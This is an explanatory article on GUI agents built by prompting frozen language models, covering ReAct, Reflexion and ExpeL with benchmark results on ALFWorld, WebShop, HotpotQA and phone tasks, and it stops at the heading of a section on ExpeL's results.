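# GUI Agents Built by Prompting: ReAct, Reflexion, ExpeL, AppAgent and Their Dependence on the Base Model

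## What is a GUI agent built by prompting?

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, icons, menus, buttons and text fields through which people operate a phone, a website or a desktop application. A GUI agent is a program in which a language model operates that interface on a user's behalf. The user writes a request such as "turn on Wi-Fi" or "delete Friday's meetings", and the agent taps, scrolls and types to carry it out.

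Between 2022 and 2024 many researchers built such agents without training a model. They took a general-purpose model as its maker supplied it (the base model), wrote instructions and examples for it, defined the actions it could choose from, and wrote a program to carry out those actions. Four methods became the standard references. In ReAct the model writes out its reasoning between actions. In Reflexion it writes a note about a failed attempt and reads the note before trying again. ExpeL turns many attempts into a list of general rules. AppAgent, the only one of the four that worked on actual screens, has a model explore a phone app and keep notes on what each button does.

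### Scripts and the moved button

People automated GUIs long before language models. Software testers did it first, to check that the buttons still worked after each change. Businesses followed with robotic process automation, in which a program replays the clicks of a routine office task. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) lists the usual tools: Selenium for websites, AutoIt and SikuliX for desktop programs, and rule-based systems that find an element by its position, colour or label. Whoever writes a script for any of these has to know in advance where the button is or what identifies it.

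The crudest tools record mouse coordinates and play them back. Memon points out in *Automatically Repairing Event Sequence-Based GUI Test Suites for Regression Testing* that such a recording breaks when a button moves by a few pixels. Better tools record which button was pressed, so their recordings survive small shifts but often break when the interface is reorganised. In Memon's example, a window has four buttons, Cut, Copy, Paste and Print, and a new version drops Print and moves the other three into a menu called Edit. The code for cutting, copying and pasting is unchanged, but three of the four recorded test sequences no longer run. One presses Print, which is gone, and the other two press several commands in a row, which now requires reopening Edit between them. The fourth, a single Cut, runs only if Edit is already open.

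Web scripts mostly use locators, short expressions that pick out an element by its identifier, its style class or its place in the page's structure. If a developer renames a button's class, a locator that uses the old name finds nothing, even though the button looks and works the same. To measure how often such breakage is the real reason for a repair, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBreak*, took 580 locator edits from four open-source projects and reran each test with the old locator on the updated application. The test failed in 449 cases. They also cite an analysis of 1,065 broken web tests in which fragile locators caused 73.6% of the failures. These test suites live in the same repository as the interface they test, whereas someone scripting another company's website gets no warning that the interface will change.

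When an application offers an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that other software can call, an agent can use it instead of clicking through the screen. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for booking a meeting in Google Calendar. One agent makes a single API call, while the other finds the date on the web page, fills in the fields and presses save. The API call is faster and fails less often. An agent that can read the screen is still useful because many applications, especially mobile apps, offer no API, while nearly all have a screen.

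### The loop

A GUI agent works in a loop. The surrounding program, called the scaffold, captures the screen as a screenshot or as text. The text usually comes from the accessibility tree, a structured description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. The scaffold sends the model this capture, the user's request and anything else the builder wants to include. The model returns a function call, which is structured output that names an action and its arguments. The scaffold executes the call and captures the new screen. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

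*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s_t*, which covers everything on the machine. The agent receives only an observation *o_t*, the part that the screen shows. Its action *a_t* takes the computer to a new state *s_{t+1}*, which yields a new observation. Because the state is only partially observable, the screen can look right while the file on disk is wrong.

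What remains is the rule by which the agent picks its action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write it as a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), where *c_t* is the context, the record of all observations and actions so far. With a subscript θ for the model's weights, the formula for a prompted agent is:

*a_t* ~ π_θ(*a* | *c_t*), with θ frozen

Given the context, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, and the agent samples one. Prompting, unlike training, doesn't change θ, so once builders have picked a model, they control only the context, the action space (the set of available actions) and the scaffold. If the model needs to know that a long press selects text in some note-taking app, either θ already contains that knowledge or someone has to add it to *c_t*.

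In practice, *c_t* contains the history along with general instructions, descriptions of the permitted actions, the user's goal, and often worked examples (few-shot examples) or notes about the app. This extra material leaves less room for the history. Xie and colleagues found that their agents did better with more history, though it made the context longer. To save space, many builders have the model summarise each step in a sentence or two and keep only the summaries. Choosing and arranging the material in *c_t* is called context engineering.

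Action spaces vary just as widely. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), a suite of phone tasks, defines a dozen action types, including click, long press, scroll, type, go back and open an app, plus a few for waiting or reporting that the task is done. At the other extreme, the model in OSWorld writes Python code, which may contain loops, to control the mouse and keyboard. A short list of actions leaves less room for error but limits what the agent can do.

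The scaffold can be thin or elaborate. *GUI Agents with Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) divides it into a perceiver, a planner, a decision maker, a memory retriever and an executor. In a prompted agent, several of these parts may be calls to the same frozen model with different prompts, so the scaffold is often simpler than the list suggests.

### One step on a settings screen

Suppose the request is "turn on Wi-Fi" and the phone shows the first page of its Settings app. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure of M3A, the agent Rawles and colleagues built to try out AndroidWorld.

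The scaffold takes a screenshot and reads the accessibility tree. It numbers the elements, draws the numbers onto the screenshot, and lists them as text: 0 is the search box, 1 is "Network & internet", 2 is "Connected devices", 3 is "Apps", and so on down the page. The context now contains the list of allowed actions, some general guidelines for operating a phone, the goal, a one-line history ("opened Settings"), the marked screenshot and the element list. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning, to the effect that Wi-Fi settings are probably under the network heading, and then with the action:

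`{"action_type": "click", "index": 1}`

The model's output is only text, so the scaffold must turn it into a touch on the phone. It parses the text, looks up the rectangle that element 1 occupies, computes the centre, say 540 pixels across and 660 down, and sends a tap there through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets a computer control an Android phone. It then waits for the display to settle, because a screenshot taken mid-animation would mislead the model, and captures the new screen, which shows "Internet", "SIMs" and "Airplane mode". M3A next calls the model again with the screens from before and after the tap, and gets back a short note on whether the action worked and what to try next. The scaffold adds this note to the history and repeats the loop.

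Even this small task can go wrong because of the scaffold or the model. If the tap arrives before the page has loaded, the scaffold is at fault. If the model clicks "Connected devices", the cause is in θ or in something the builder left out of *c_t*. Two screens later, the model has to check whether the Wi-Fi switch is already on, because tapping it then would turn Wi-Fi off. Rawles and colleagues report that agents sometimes had trouble confirming that Wi-Fi was on. They also found that the success rate varied when they repeated the same tasks with identical parameters. They attribute this to randomness in the model, which the "~" in the formula represents.

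These methods solve the problem of moved buttons to a fair degree. Rawles and colleagues reran M3A on an older phone with an older version of Android, where the layouts differ, and it completed 28.4% of the tasks. Three runs on the original phone, with different task details, had given 26.3%, 27.6% and 33.2%, so the change of layout made no visible difference. But two neighbouring Android versions are a mild test, and Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison with API agents, still count redesigns, pop-up windows and renamed elements among the things that break GUI agents. AndroidWorld provides little evidence on this, because its tasks vary names, phone numbers and dates but not the look of the interface, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) observes. M3A also failed about seven tasks in ten on both phones, so coping with the layout change did not make it reliable.

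### Function calls, trained and parsed

The term "function call" covers two arrangements. In the older one, the prompt describes the actions in ordinary text, the model replies in ordinary text, and the scaffold searches the reply for a command it can run. ReAct worked this way. Its prompt contained a few worked examples with commands such as `search[entity]` and `finish[answer]`, and the model continued the pattern without having been trained to write commands in that form.

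The newer arrangement uses models trained to call functions. In June 2023, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a request needs a function and to answer in JSON, a text format of named fields, that matches the function's definition. Developers describe their functions in a separate field of the API request. In the company's example, a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday becomes a call to `send_email` with an address and a message body.

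In both arrangements, the scaffold executes the actions, not the model. With parsed text, the answer's format comes from *c_t*, and the scaffold has to catch formatting errors. With function calling, the model's developer has trained some of the format into θ. That training teaches nothing about screens, so the model can still produce a correctly formatted call that taps the wrong button.

Parsed text is still in use. The phone benchmark *AndroidLens* (2026) lists its actions in the prompt as plain text and has to adjust them to the model in use. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet use absolute screen coordinates, while the Gemini 2.5 models use coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. An agent's builder has to know each model's conventions.

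The term "function call" usually means a single gesture for a GUI agent, whereas for an API agent it means a call that does the whole job, such as creating a calendar event.

### Why builders left the weights alone

Builders prompted models instead of training them mostly because they had no access to the weights of the strongest ones. A few companies offered those models only through APIs that accepted text and images and returned text. Wang, Liu and colleagues tabulate nine GUI agents built by prompting, and all nine run on closed models: PaLM, ChatGPT, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AppAgent*, judged that open models still trailed GPT-4V, so a builder who wanted to train a model had to accept a weaker one.

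Training also needed data that hardly anyone had. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call collecting a large set of app demonstrations "a formidable task", and they doubted that a model trained on some apps would work on others with different icons and logic. Writing a prompt took much less work. For ReAct, people solved an example and wrote their thoughts alongside the actions they had taken, and one to six such examples were enough.

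*A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks of general-purpose models, including API fees, possible rate limits, limited knowledge of how interfaces work, and trouble locating an element on a crowded screen. Locating an element is called grounding. If the model keeps missing a small icon, a builder who relies on prompting cannot correct the model itself. The only remedies are to describe the icon in the context, to number the elements so that the model can choose a number instead of a position (as AppAgent does), or to add another program that locates the elements.

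### What the benchmarks test

Researchers compare these agents by success rate, the share of test tasks completed, often on the same few benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, where the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to find and move objects. WebShop is a simulated online store, where the agent must buy a product that matches a written request. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP, and a script for each task checks the outcome. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, 15 of them in Settings, across 20 apps on an emulated phone, and determines success mainly by checking the phone's files, databases and system settings.

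ReAct, Reflexion and ExpeL became known for their results on text tasks. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) nevertheless lists all three beside AppAgent as early ways of automating GUIs. This is wrong about what the three papers tested but fair enough as a description of their influence, since Rawles and colleagues say that M3A combines ReAct-style and Reflexion-style prompting.

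According to the same passage, these methods show promise, but their effectiveness "relies on the MLLM's general capability, manual experience, and sensitivity to instructions" (an MLLM, or multimodal large language model, accepts images as well as text). In other words, a prompted agent can be only as good as its base model, people have to supply much of what it knows about the task, and its results change when someone rewords the prompt.

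Wang and colleagues make this claim in a section on related work and run no experiment there to support it. They also have an interest in it, because they are promoting a competing approach, a small model they trained on screens. But the claim is testable, because each part of it corresponds to something in the formula. We can test the first part by swapping θ and holding everything else fixed, and the second by removing the hand-written material from *c_t* and measuring how far the success rate falls. We can test the third by rewording *c_t* or exchanging its examples, keeping the task the same, and measuring the success rate again.

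## How does ReAct get a language model to act?

The simplest way to get a language model to act is to have it continue transcripts that alternate between what the environment returned and what a person did next. Yao and colleagues call this method Act and use it as their control. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, adds the person's written thoughts between some of the actions.

A model that writes only commands, without thoughts, does badly when the right move depends on several earlier events. In one ALFWorld game, the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. Working this way, Google's PaLM-540B, the base model in most of the experiments, found a knife on its second move. It picked the knife up, walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in a sink it had not gone to. The game returned "Nothing happens." The model went around the three countertops, tried again, got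 the same result and kept repeating this. To do better, it had to work out, while choosing a single command, that it already held the knife, that washing came next and that it had to be at the sink to wash it.

### Thoughts as actions

ReAct gives the model somewhere to do that working out. If A is the set of commands the environment accepts, ReAct enlarges it to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model might write. An output from L is a thought. The scaffold executes a command and appends the result to the context, whereas it only appends a thought:

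- after a command *a_t*: *c_{t+1}* = (*c_t*, *a_t*, *o_{t+1}*)
- after a thought *â_t*: *c_{t+1}* = (*c_t*, *â_t*)

The thought *â_t* is text that the model adds to its own prompt, and it does not change the environment. Its only effect is that the model draws its next output from π_θ(· | *c_t*, *â_t*) instead of π_θ(· | *c_t*), with the same frozen weights θ.

In the knife game, the model with thoughts picked up the knife, then wrote that it now had one and next needed to go to the sink and clean it. Its next command, "go to sinkbasin 1", nearly repeated that thought. The thoughts did not help it find the knife, though. At the start, it listed the likely places for a knife, with cabinets and drawers first, and then took eleven moves to find one, while the model without thoughts took two. On the way, it passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any.

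In ReAct's prompts, a thought looks like a command. It is `think:` followed by a sentence in ALFWorld and `think[...]` in WebShop. The environment replies "OK.", which carries no information.

Because L has no limits, an agent could hardly learn to use it by trial and error. Even plain commands are hard to learn that way. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) calculated in *ALFWorld* that an agent writing ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) has a chance of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of producing a valid command, and their reinforcement-learning agent made no real progress. A large pretrained model already writes sensible sentences, so the examples only have to show it what kind to write, and where.

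The right number of thoughts depends on the task. For HotpotQA, which is mostly reasoning, Yao and colleagues had the model alternate strictly between thought, action and observation. An ALFWorld game can take more than 50 steps, and a thought before each would mostly repeat the last one. The ALFWorld examples therefore contain thoughts only at turning points, such as splitting the goal into parts or noting that one part is done, and Yao and colleagues left the timing of new thoughts to the model.

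### One purchase, with and without thoughts

A short WebShop example shows the difference. The request is for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Both versions of the agent run on PaLM-540B and begin with the same search.

| Commands only | With thoughts |
|---|---|
| Searches for the product | Searches for the product |
| Opens the top result: strawberry banana crisps, pack of 100, $85 | *Thought:* the top result has the wrong flavour, the next is a different snack, the third is banana crisps and worth checking |
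| Buys it | Opens the banana crisps |
| | *Thought:* the item comes in apple cinnamon and in a pack of six, and looks good to buy |
| | Selects apple cinnamon, selects the pack of 16, buys |
| **Score: 0.125** | **Score: 1.0** |

In its thought after the search, the model compares each result with the request before it clicks. On the product page, it uses a thought to match words in the request to button names, because it has to select the flavour and size before it buys.

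That second thought also contains a mistake. The model wrote "pack of 6" but then correctly clicked the pack of 16. It could do this because it conditions each action on the whole context, which still included the original request. Yao and colleagues count it as an advantage of ReAct that people can read the reasoning behind an action, but here the reasoning would have led a reader to expect the wrong click.

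The scores come from a formula in *WebShop* by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), whose first author, Shunyu Yao, also led the work on ReAct:

*r* = *r*_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

Attributes are features such as "waterproof", options are choices such as size and colour, and the price term is 1 if the product is cheap enough and 0 otherwise. The factor *r*_type lowers the score of a product that is the wrong kind of thing, such as plant-based meat in place of butter. A purchase counts as a success only if *r* equals 1, so buying a product that matches everything but the size is a failure.

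### Writing the prompts

Human annotators wrote six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues found that more examples did not help.

ALFWorld has six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. For each type, the annotators wrote up three games picked at random from the training set. Each prompt held two of the three games, and counting both orders gave six prompts per type. The researchers made the Act prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same games. They seem to have missed one, because the printed Act prompt for cleaning tasks still contains a thought near the end.

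Eighteen annotated games is very little data, but the agent also benefited from how the examples were chosen. An agent with a cleaning task saw two cleaning examples, so the scaffold needed the task type in advance, which phone users do not provide with their requests.

ReAct needed only one example for WebShop, the purchase of a three-ounce citrus deodorant. The annotator's last thought in that example lists the options in quotation marks and ends with "seems good to buy". The model's last thought when buying the banana chips follows the same pattern, including those words. This may explain its mistake with the pack size, since the pattern includes a size and "pack of 6" was the first one on the page.

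### Results in 2022

The table gives percentages for PaLM-540B, which is now several generations old. The reasoning-only method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step but cannot look anything up.

| | ALFWorld (134 games) | WebShop (500 requests) | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only (Act) | 45 (best prompt) | 30.1 | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 71 best, 57 average, 48 worst | 40.0 | 27.4 | 60.9 |
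| Reasoning only | – | – | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Systems trained for the task | 37 | 29.1 | 67.5 | 89.5 |
| Expert humans | – | 59.6 | – | – |

ReAct's 71% on ALFWorld comes from the best of six prompts, as judged on the same 134 games, so the average of 57% is a fairer estimate of how a new prompt would do. ReAct ranks above Act either way, because even the worst ReAct prompt beat the best Act prompt.

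The size of ReAct's lead over Act depends on the choice of prompt. Yao and colleagues also report the best result from any of the six prompts for each type of task. Multiplied by the number of games of each type, these results add up to 101 wins out of 134 for ReAct (75%) and 85 for Act (63%). Choosing the best prompt for each type would therefore shrink the lead from 26 percentage points to 12. On tasks with two objects to find and put away, both methods won at most 41% of games.

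The trained agent in the ALFWorld column is BUTLER, which learned by imitating about 100,000 expert games for each task type. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that Micheli and Fleuret did much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 on 3,553 games, but leave that agent out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types at once.

On WebShop, ReAct prompted with one example containing two thoughts beat an agent trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions. It still fell well short of expert humans, and of the average human, who succeeded half the time according to *WebShop*. The experts visited 11.3 pages per purchase on average, against 4.5 for the best-scoring trained agent, and changed their search terms when the results disappointed them. One expert looking for window shades 66 inches wide and high found nothing suitable using the wording of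 the request, then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades" and found them. Yao and colleagues say this kind of exploration was still hard for prompted models.

Looking things up helped less with questions. ReAct beat reasoning alone on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ in one small fact, but scored two points lower on HotpotQA. That gap is weak evidence against ReAct, because *ReAct Prompting*, the project's code page, lists 29.4% for the same method and model on HotpotQA, apparently from a random subset of 500 questions. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the scaffold switched to reasoning alone, sampled 21 answers and took a majority vote. This combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, but systems trained for the task were still almost twice as accurate.

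The code page also compares two base models. When GPT-3 replaced PaLM-540B, ReAct's score rose from 70.9% to 78.4% on ALFWorld, but fell from 40% to 35.8% on WebShop and from 62.2% to 54% on FEVER. With much smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct did worse on HotpotQA than prompts without any thoughts or actions.

Yao and colleagues also tested the content of the thoughts by rewriting the ALFWorld examples so that the thoughts named only the goal and the current subgoal, roughly as in Inner Monologue, an earlier method for controlling robots. The thoughts no longer marked a subgoal as finished or suggested where an object might be. The best prompt then reached 53% and the average was 48%. In the knife game, the model now wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. The content of the thoughts evidently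 matters, but the experiment does not settle whether their position between the actions matters too, which other researchers tested later.

### How ReAct failed

To see where the errors came from, Yao and colleagues drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs at random for ReAct, and as many for reasoning alone, and labelled all 200 by hand. Among the incorrect runs, they found:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning only |
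|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |

None of ReAct's failures came from invented facts, which is the paper's best evidence for letting a model look things up. But ReAct reasoned worse. Yao and colleagues blame the format, since a model that must stop to search after every thought has less freedom to build an argument.

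Loops are the failure that matters most for agents. The model writes a thought and an action, gets nowhere, and then writes the same thought and action again. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. If an action fails and the reply is uninformative, the context barely changes, so the most probable action may well stay the same. Shridhar and colleagues had already seen BUTLER get stuck repeating failed actions. They addressed this by having it consider several alternative wordings after a failed command (beam search). Without beam search, BUTLER's success rate in unfamiliar rooms fell from 37% to 22%.

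The useless searches had a simpler cause, a weak search tool. It returned only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the model gave the title, and a list of similar titles if not. For example, when asked about a goddess associated with Frigg, the model searched for "goddess frigg" and got an error with a list of suggestions. Yao and colleagues made the tool weak on purpose, to force the model to reason about what to look for, so the set-up accounts for some of the 23%.

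The failures in the bottom row barely count as errors. In one, the model answered "Israeli" where the dataset has "Israel-American". But 6% of ReAct's answers that were marked correct rested on invented facts or reasoning. Asked whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first, the model looked up a district of Venice and a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco was older, and was marked correct.

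A person can repair a run by editing the model's thoughts, because they are only text in the context. In one ALFWorld game the model was about to lose, a person deleted a sentence the model had made up from one thought and added a hint to another, and the model then finished the task. Yao and colleagues give only this example and leave a proper study for later.

### From text to screens

GUI agents adopted ReAct's cycle of observing, thinking and acting. *Mobile-Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on its prompt format for a phone agent that runs on GPT-4V. At each step the model writes an observation, a thought and an action, and the action must be one of eight operations, such as opening an app or tapping a piece of text. In ReAct the environment supplies the observation, so the model can rely on it, but in Mobile-Agent the model writes its own description of the screenshot and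 the steps so far. If it misreads the screen, the error carries into the thought that follows.

ReAct was tested in environments where the agent acts by writing text commands. In WebShop, human shoppers in the study used ordinary web pages, while the models got a plain-text version without the clutter. Buttons have names, and the agent clicks one by writing its name. Yao, Chen and colleagues considered using raw pixels but decided against it because they thought mouse clicks at that level carried too little meaning. ALFWorld goes further and gives each object a name and number. When the agent writes "go to fridge 1", the game moves it there. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses ALFWorld this way, with ten such commands listed in the prompt.

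Shridhar and colleagues had measured how much this convenience helps, because every ALFWorld game has a matching version in a simulated 3D house. BUTLER completed 35% of the unfamiliar tasks in text but 10% in the 3D house, where it depended on one program to recognise objects in images and another to steer. With perfect recognition and steering, it completed 26%. Part of the remaining gap came from physical details that the text version ignores, such as whether a large pot fits into a microwave. BUTLER was a far weaker agent than PaLM-540B, so these figures do not apply to PaLM-540B, but any agent that moves from text to images has the same extra work to do.

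A real website also gives the agent much more to read. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) counted 423 elements on one car-rental page, whose code came to 186,490 tokens. A screenshot of the page took only 1,445 tokens, but it has no button identifiers for the agent to write in its action. The agent therefore has to match "click Find Your Truck" to a particular element on the page, a step called grounding.

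Zheng and colleagues tested choosing an action separately from carrying it out. GPT-4V looked at the page and described the next action in words, and a person carried it out on the website. With this help, the agent completed 51.1% of tasks on live sites. On saved pages, the best automatic method of finding the described element, a step called grounding, still trailed human grounding by 20 to 30%. GPT-4V often described the right button but then picked the wrong one from the numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot, an error that a better thought would not have prevented.

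## How do Reflexion and ExpeL learn from experience without training?

A ReAct agent starts every task from the same prompt. If it wastes thirty moves on a failed command in one game, it may well do the same in the next, because the scaffold discards the record of the first game and the weights θ never change. Reinforcement learning, the usual remedy, adjusts the weights after successes and failures, but this requires many attempts and access to the weights. Reflexion and ExpeL instead put text about earlier attempts into the context.

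### Reflexion's loop

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the agent into three parts. The actor attempts the task, usually as a ReAct agent. The evaluator scores the attempt. The self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the attempt and its score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The full record of an attempt, with its observations, thoughts and actions in order, is called a trajectory. Trial *t* runs as follows:

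1. The actor produces a trajectory *τ_t*, with the notes from earlier trials in its context.
2. The evaluator computes a score, *r_t* = M_e(*τ_t*).
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model writes a note *sr_t* from the trajectory, the score and the earlier notes.
4. The scaffold adds *sr_t* to the memory, resets the environment and starts trial *t* + 1.

The loop ends when an attempt passes or the trials run out. The memory keeps only the last one to three notes so that the prompt fits within the model's context limit.

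The score is often just "failed", which doesn't show which of thirty actions caused the failure. The note has to identify the mistake, so its quality depends on how well the model can diagnose its own trajectory.

The evaluator differs from task to task. For HotpotQA, it compares the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset. For programming, the model writes up to six tests and runs them. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule by hand. The agent stops and reflects if it repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than 3 cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions in a game. In another version, a language model decides this instead.

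In one of their games, a note helped the agent complete a task it had failed. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then looked for a lamp on desk 2. There was none, but the agent wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. Both times the game replied, "Nothing happens." In its note, the model concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp, which completed the task.

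This note's diagnosis is doubtful. The order was not the problem, since the agent again took the mug first on the successful trial. The lamp's location was the useful part, and it helped only because the reset put the lamp back on the same desk.

### 130 of 134

With the hand-written rule, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over 12 trials. A comparison agent that restarted after each failure without writing notes finished about 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Its typical error was to act as if it held an object it had never picked up. Shinn and colleagues say that notes help the agent either find an early mistake in a long attempt or search a cluttered room over several trials.

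These figures are cumulative, so a game counts as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeded. They are not comparable with the 57% that ReAct averaged in single attempts.

Other researchers have since run Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld games with different models. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) both reported well below 130 games solved.

| | Base model | Attempts | Restarts without notes | Restarts with notes |
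|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues | GPT-3 | 12 | about 75% | 97% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | – | 54% |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 75% | 76% |

The runs differ in model, number of attempts and other settings (Zhao and colleagues allowed only 20 moves per game), so we cannot tell from the table which difference mattered. But anyone who quotes the 97% as Reflexion's result should know that it is the highest of three quite different results.

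Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its notes were not helpful either. A note saying "I bought the wrong item" does not contain a better search term. The paper explains that a shopping agent has to try varied searches because shop search engines handle ambiguous wording poorly. In ALFWorld, the agent can see the permissible actions in the game's text, and Wikipedia searches can be less precise.

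### The note or the extra attempt?

Models sample their outputs, so an agent that tries again will sometimes succeed by luck. To test whether the notes help, retrying with notes has to be compared with the same number of attempts without them. Shinn and colleagues did this on HotpotQA and found that plain retrying solved none of the questions that had failed on the first attempt. With GPT-4o mini, however, Bai and colleagues found that plain retrying raised the success rate from 36% to 50% over five attempts, while retrying with notes reached 49%.

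Bai and colleagues also ran the comparison on WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small computer-control tasks. They used three recent models with six attempts per task, and both versions shared the first attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 |
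| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Notes helped in four settings and hurt in two, and the two where they hurt used the same model. The 16-point gain on WebShop is large, so the failure that Shinn and colleagues saw there does not happen with every model.

Notes can hurt when they diagnose a failure incompletely, because the agent then keeps trying the wrong approach. In one WebShop case, the agent with notes failed all six attempts, while the one without them happened to try a different product and succeeded on its second. Bai and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld by randomly hiding the notes before some retries. Agents that always saw their notes stopped improving at the third trial, with 76.1% of games solved, while those whose notes were hidden a quarter of the time reached 81.3%. Agents that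 always saw their notes solved 15 games that plain retrying missed, but missed 13 that plain retrying solved. Differences of this size on 134 games are mostly within the margin of error, but the two lists of solved games suggest that notes change which games the agent solves as much as they raise the total.

Their own method, VEX², prompts the model to list several explanations for the failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed purchase of foundation make-up, the model had five attempts left and assigned three to finding a different product, two to rechecking the options on the same page, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retrying in all six settings, although with GLM-4.7-FlashX the gains were within the margin of error.

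How much reflection helps also depends on what the feedback contains. In *DecompGym* (2026), models design algorithms for optimisation problems, and a checker gives feedback on each attempt. Of 119 cases that failed at first, one retry with reflection solved 94, while one plain retry solved 67. The gap was widest where the feedback identified the defect. When GPT-6 Luna failed, the feedback mostly showed only that the result had missed the target, and within three attempts the model solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without. By the tenth attempt, plain retries had solved nearly as many problems as retries with reflection across all models.

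### ExpeL: practice first, then one attempt

Reflexion's notes concern a single task and don't help the agent with later ones. Zhao and colleagues designed ExpeL, short for experiential learning, for an agent that practises on some tasks and then gets one attempt at each new one. ExpeL works in three stages.

In ExpeL's gathering stage, the agent attempts a set of training tasks using Reflexion, with up to three retries each. The scaffold stores every trajectory, failed or successful, in an experience pool.

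**Extracting insights.** GPT-4 reads the pool in portions and maintains a numbered list of general rules, which starts out empty. A portion contains either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes at different tasks (eight for ALFWorld). After each portion, the model may carry out up to four operations on the list, at most one per existing rule:

| Operation | What it does | Importance count |
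|---|---|---|
| ADD | Writes a new rule | Starts at 2 |
| EDIT | Rewrites a rule to improve it or make it more general | +1 |
| UPVOTE | Confirms a rule | +1 |
| DOWNVOTE | Marks a rule as contradicted or redundant | −1 |

The scaffold deletes a rule when its count reaches 0, which takes two objections in a row for a new rule. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful attempt can be clumsy and lead to a bad rule.

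**Using them.** When a new task *t* arrives, the scaffold puts the whole list of insights into the prompt. It also looks up the successful attempts at the most similar tasks and inserts them as worked examples. To measure similarity, it converts each task description into a vector *e*(*t*) and picks the *k* past successes *t_i* with the largest inner product *e*(*t*) · *e*(*t_i*), with *k* = 2 for ALFWorld. The agent then acts according to

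*a* ~ π_θ(*a* | insights, *k* similar successes, history)

and gets one attempt. The lookup replaces a step that ReAct's builders did by hand, when they gave the agent examples of the same type as its task.

One insight ExpeL drew from ALFWorld was that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. Asked to cool a pan, the ReAct agent searched countertops, cabinets and drawers and failed, while the ExpeL agent went to the burners and found the pan on the second one. An insight from HotpotQA was that, after several fruitless searches, the answer may be in the earlier results. When a question asked which team a player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939, ReAct gave up and answered "No information available". ExpeL went back to an earlier search result about a player for the Oklahoma Sooners, wrote that it would proceed on an assumption, and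 answered correctly. HotpotQA does not penalise wrong guesses more than blank answers, so a rule that encourages guessing can only help there, but the same rule could be harmful for an agent that is about to press a button.

### ExpeL's results

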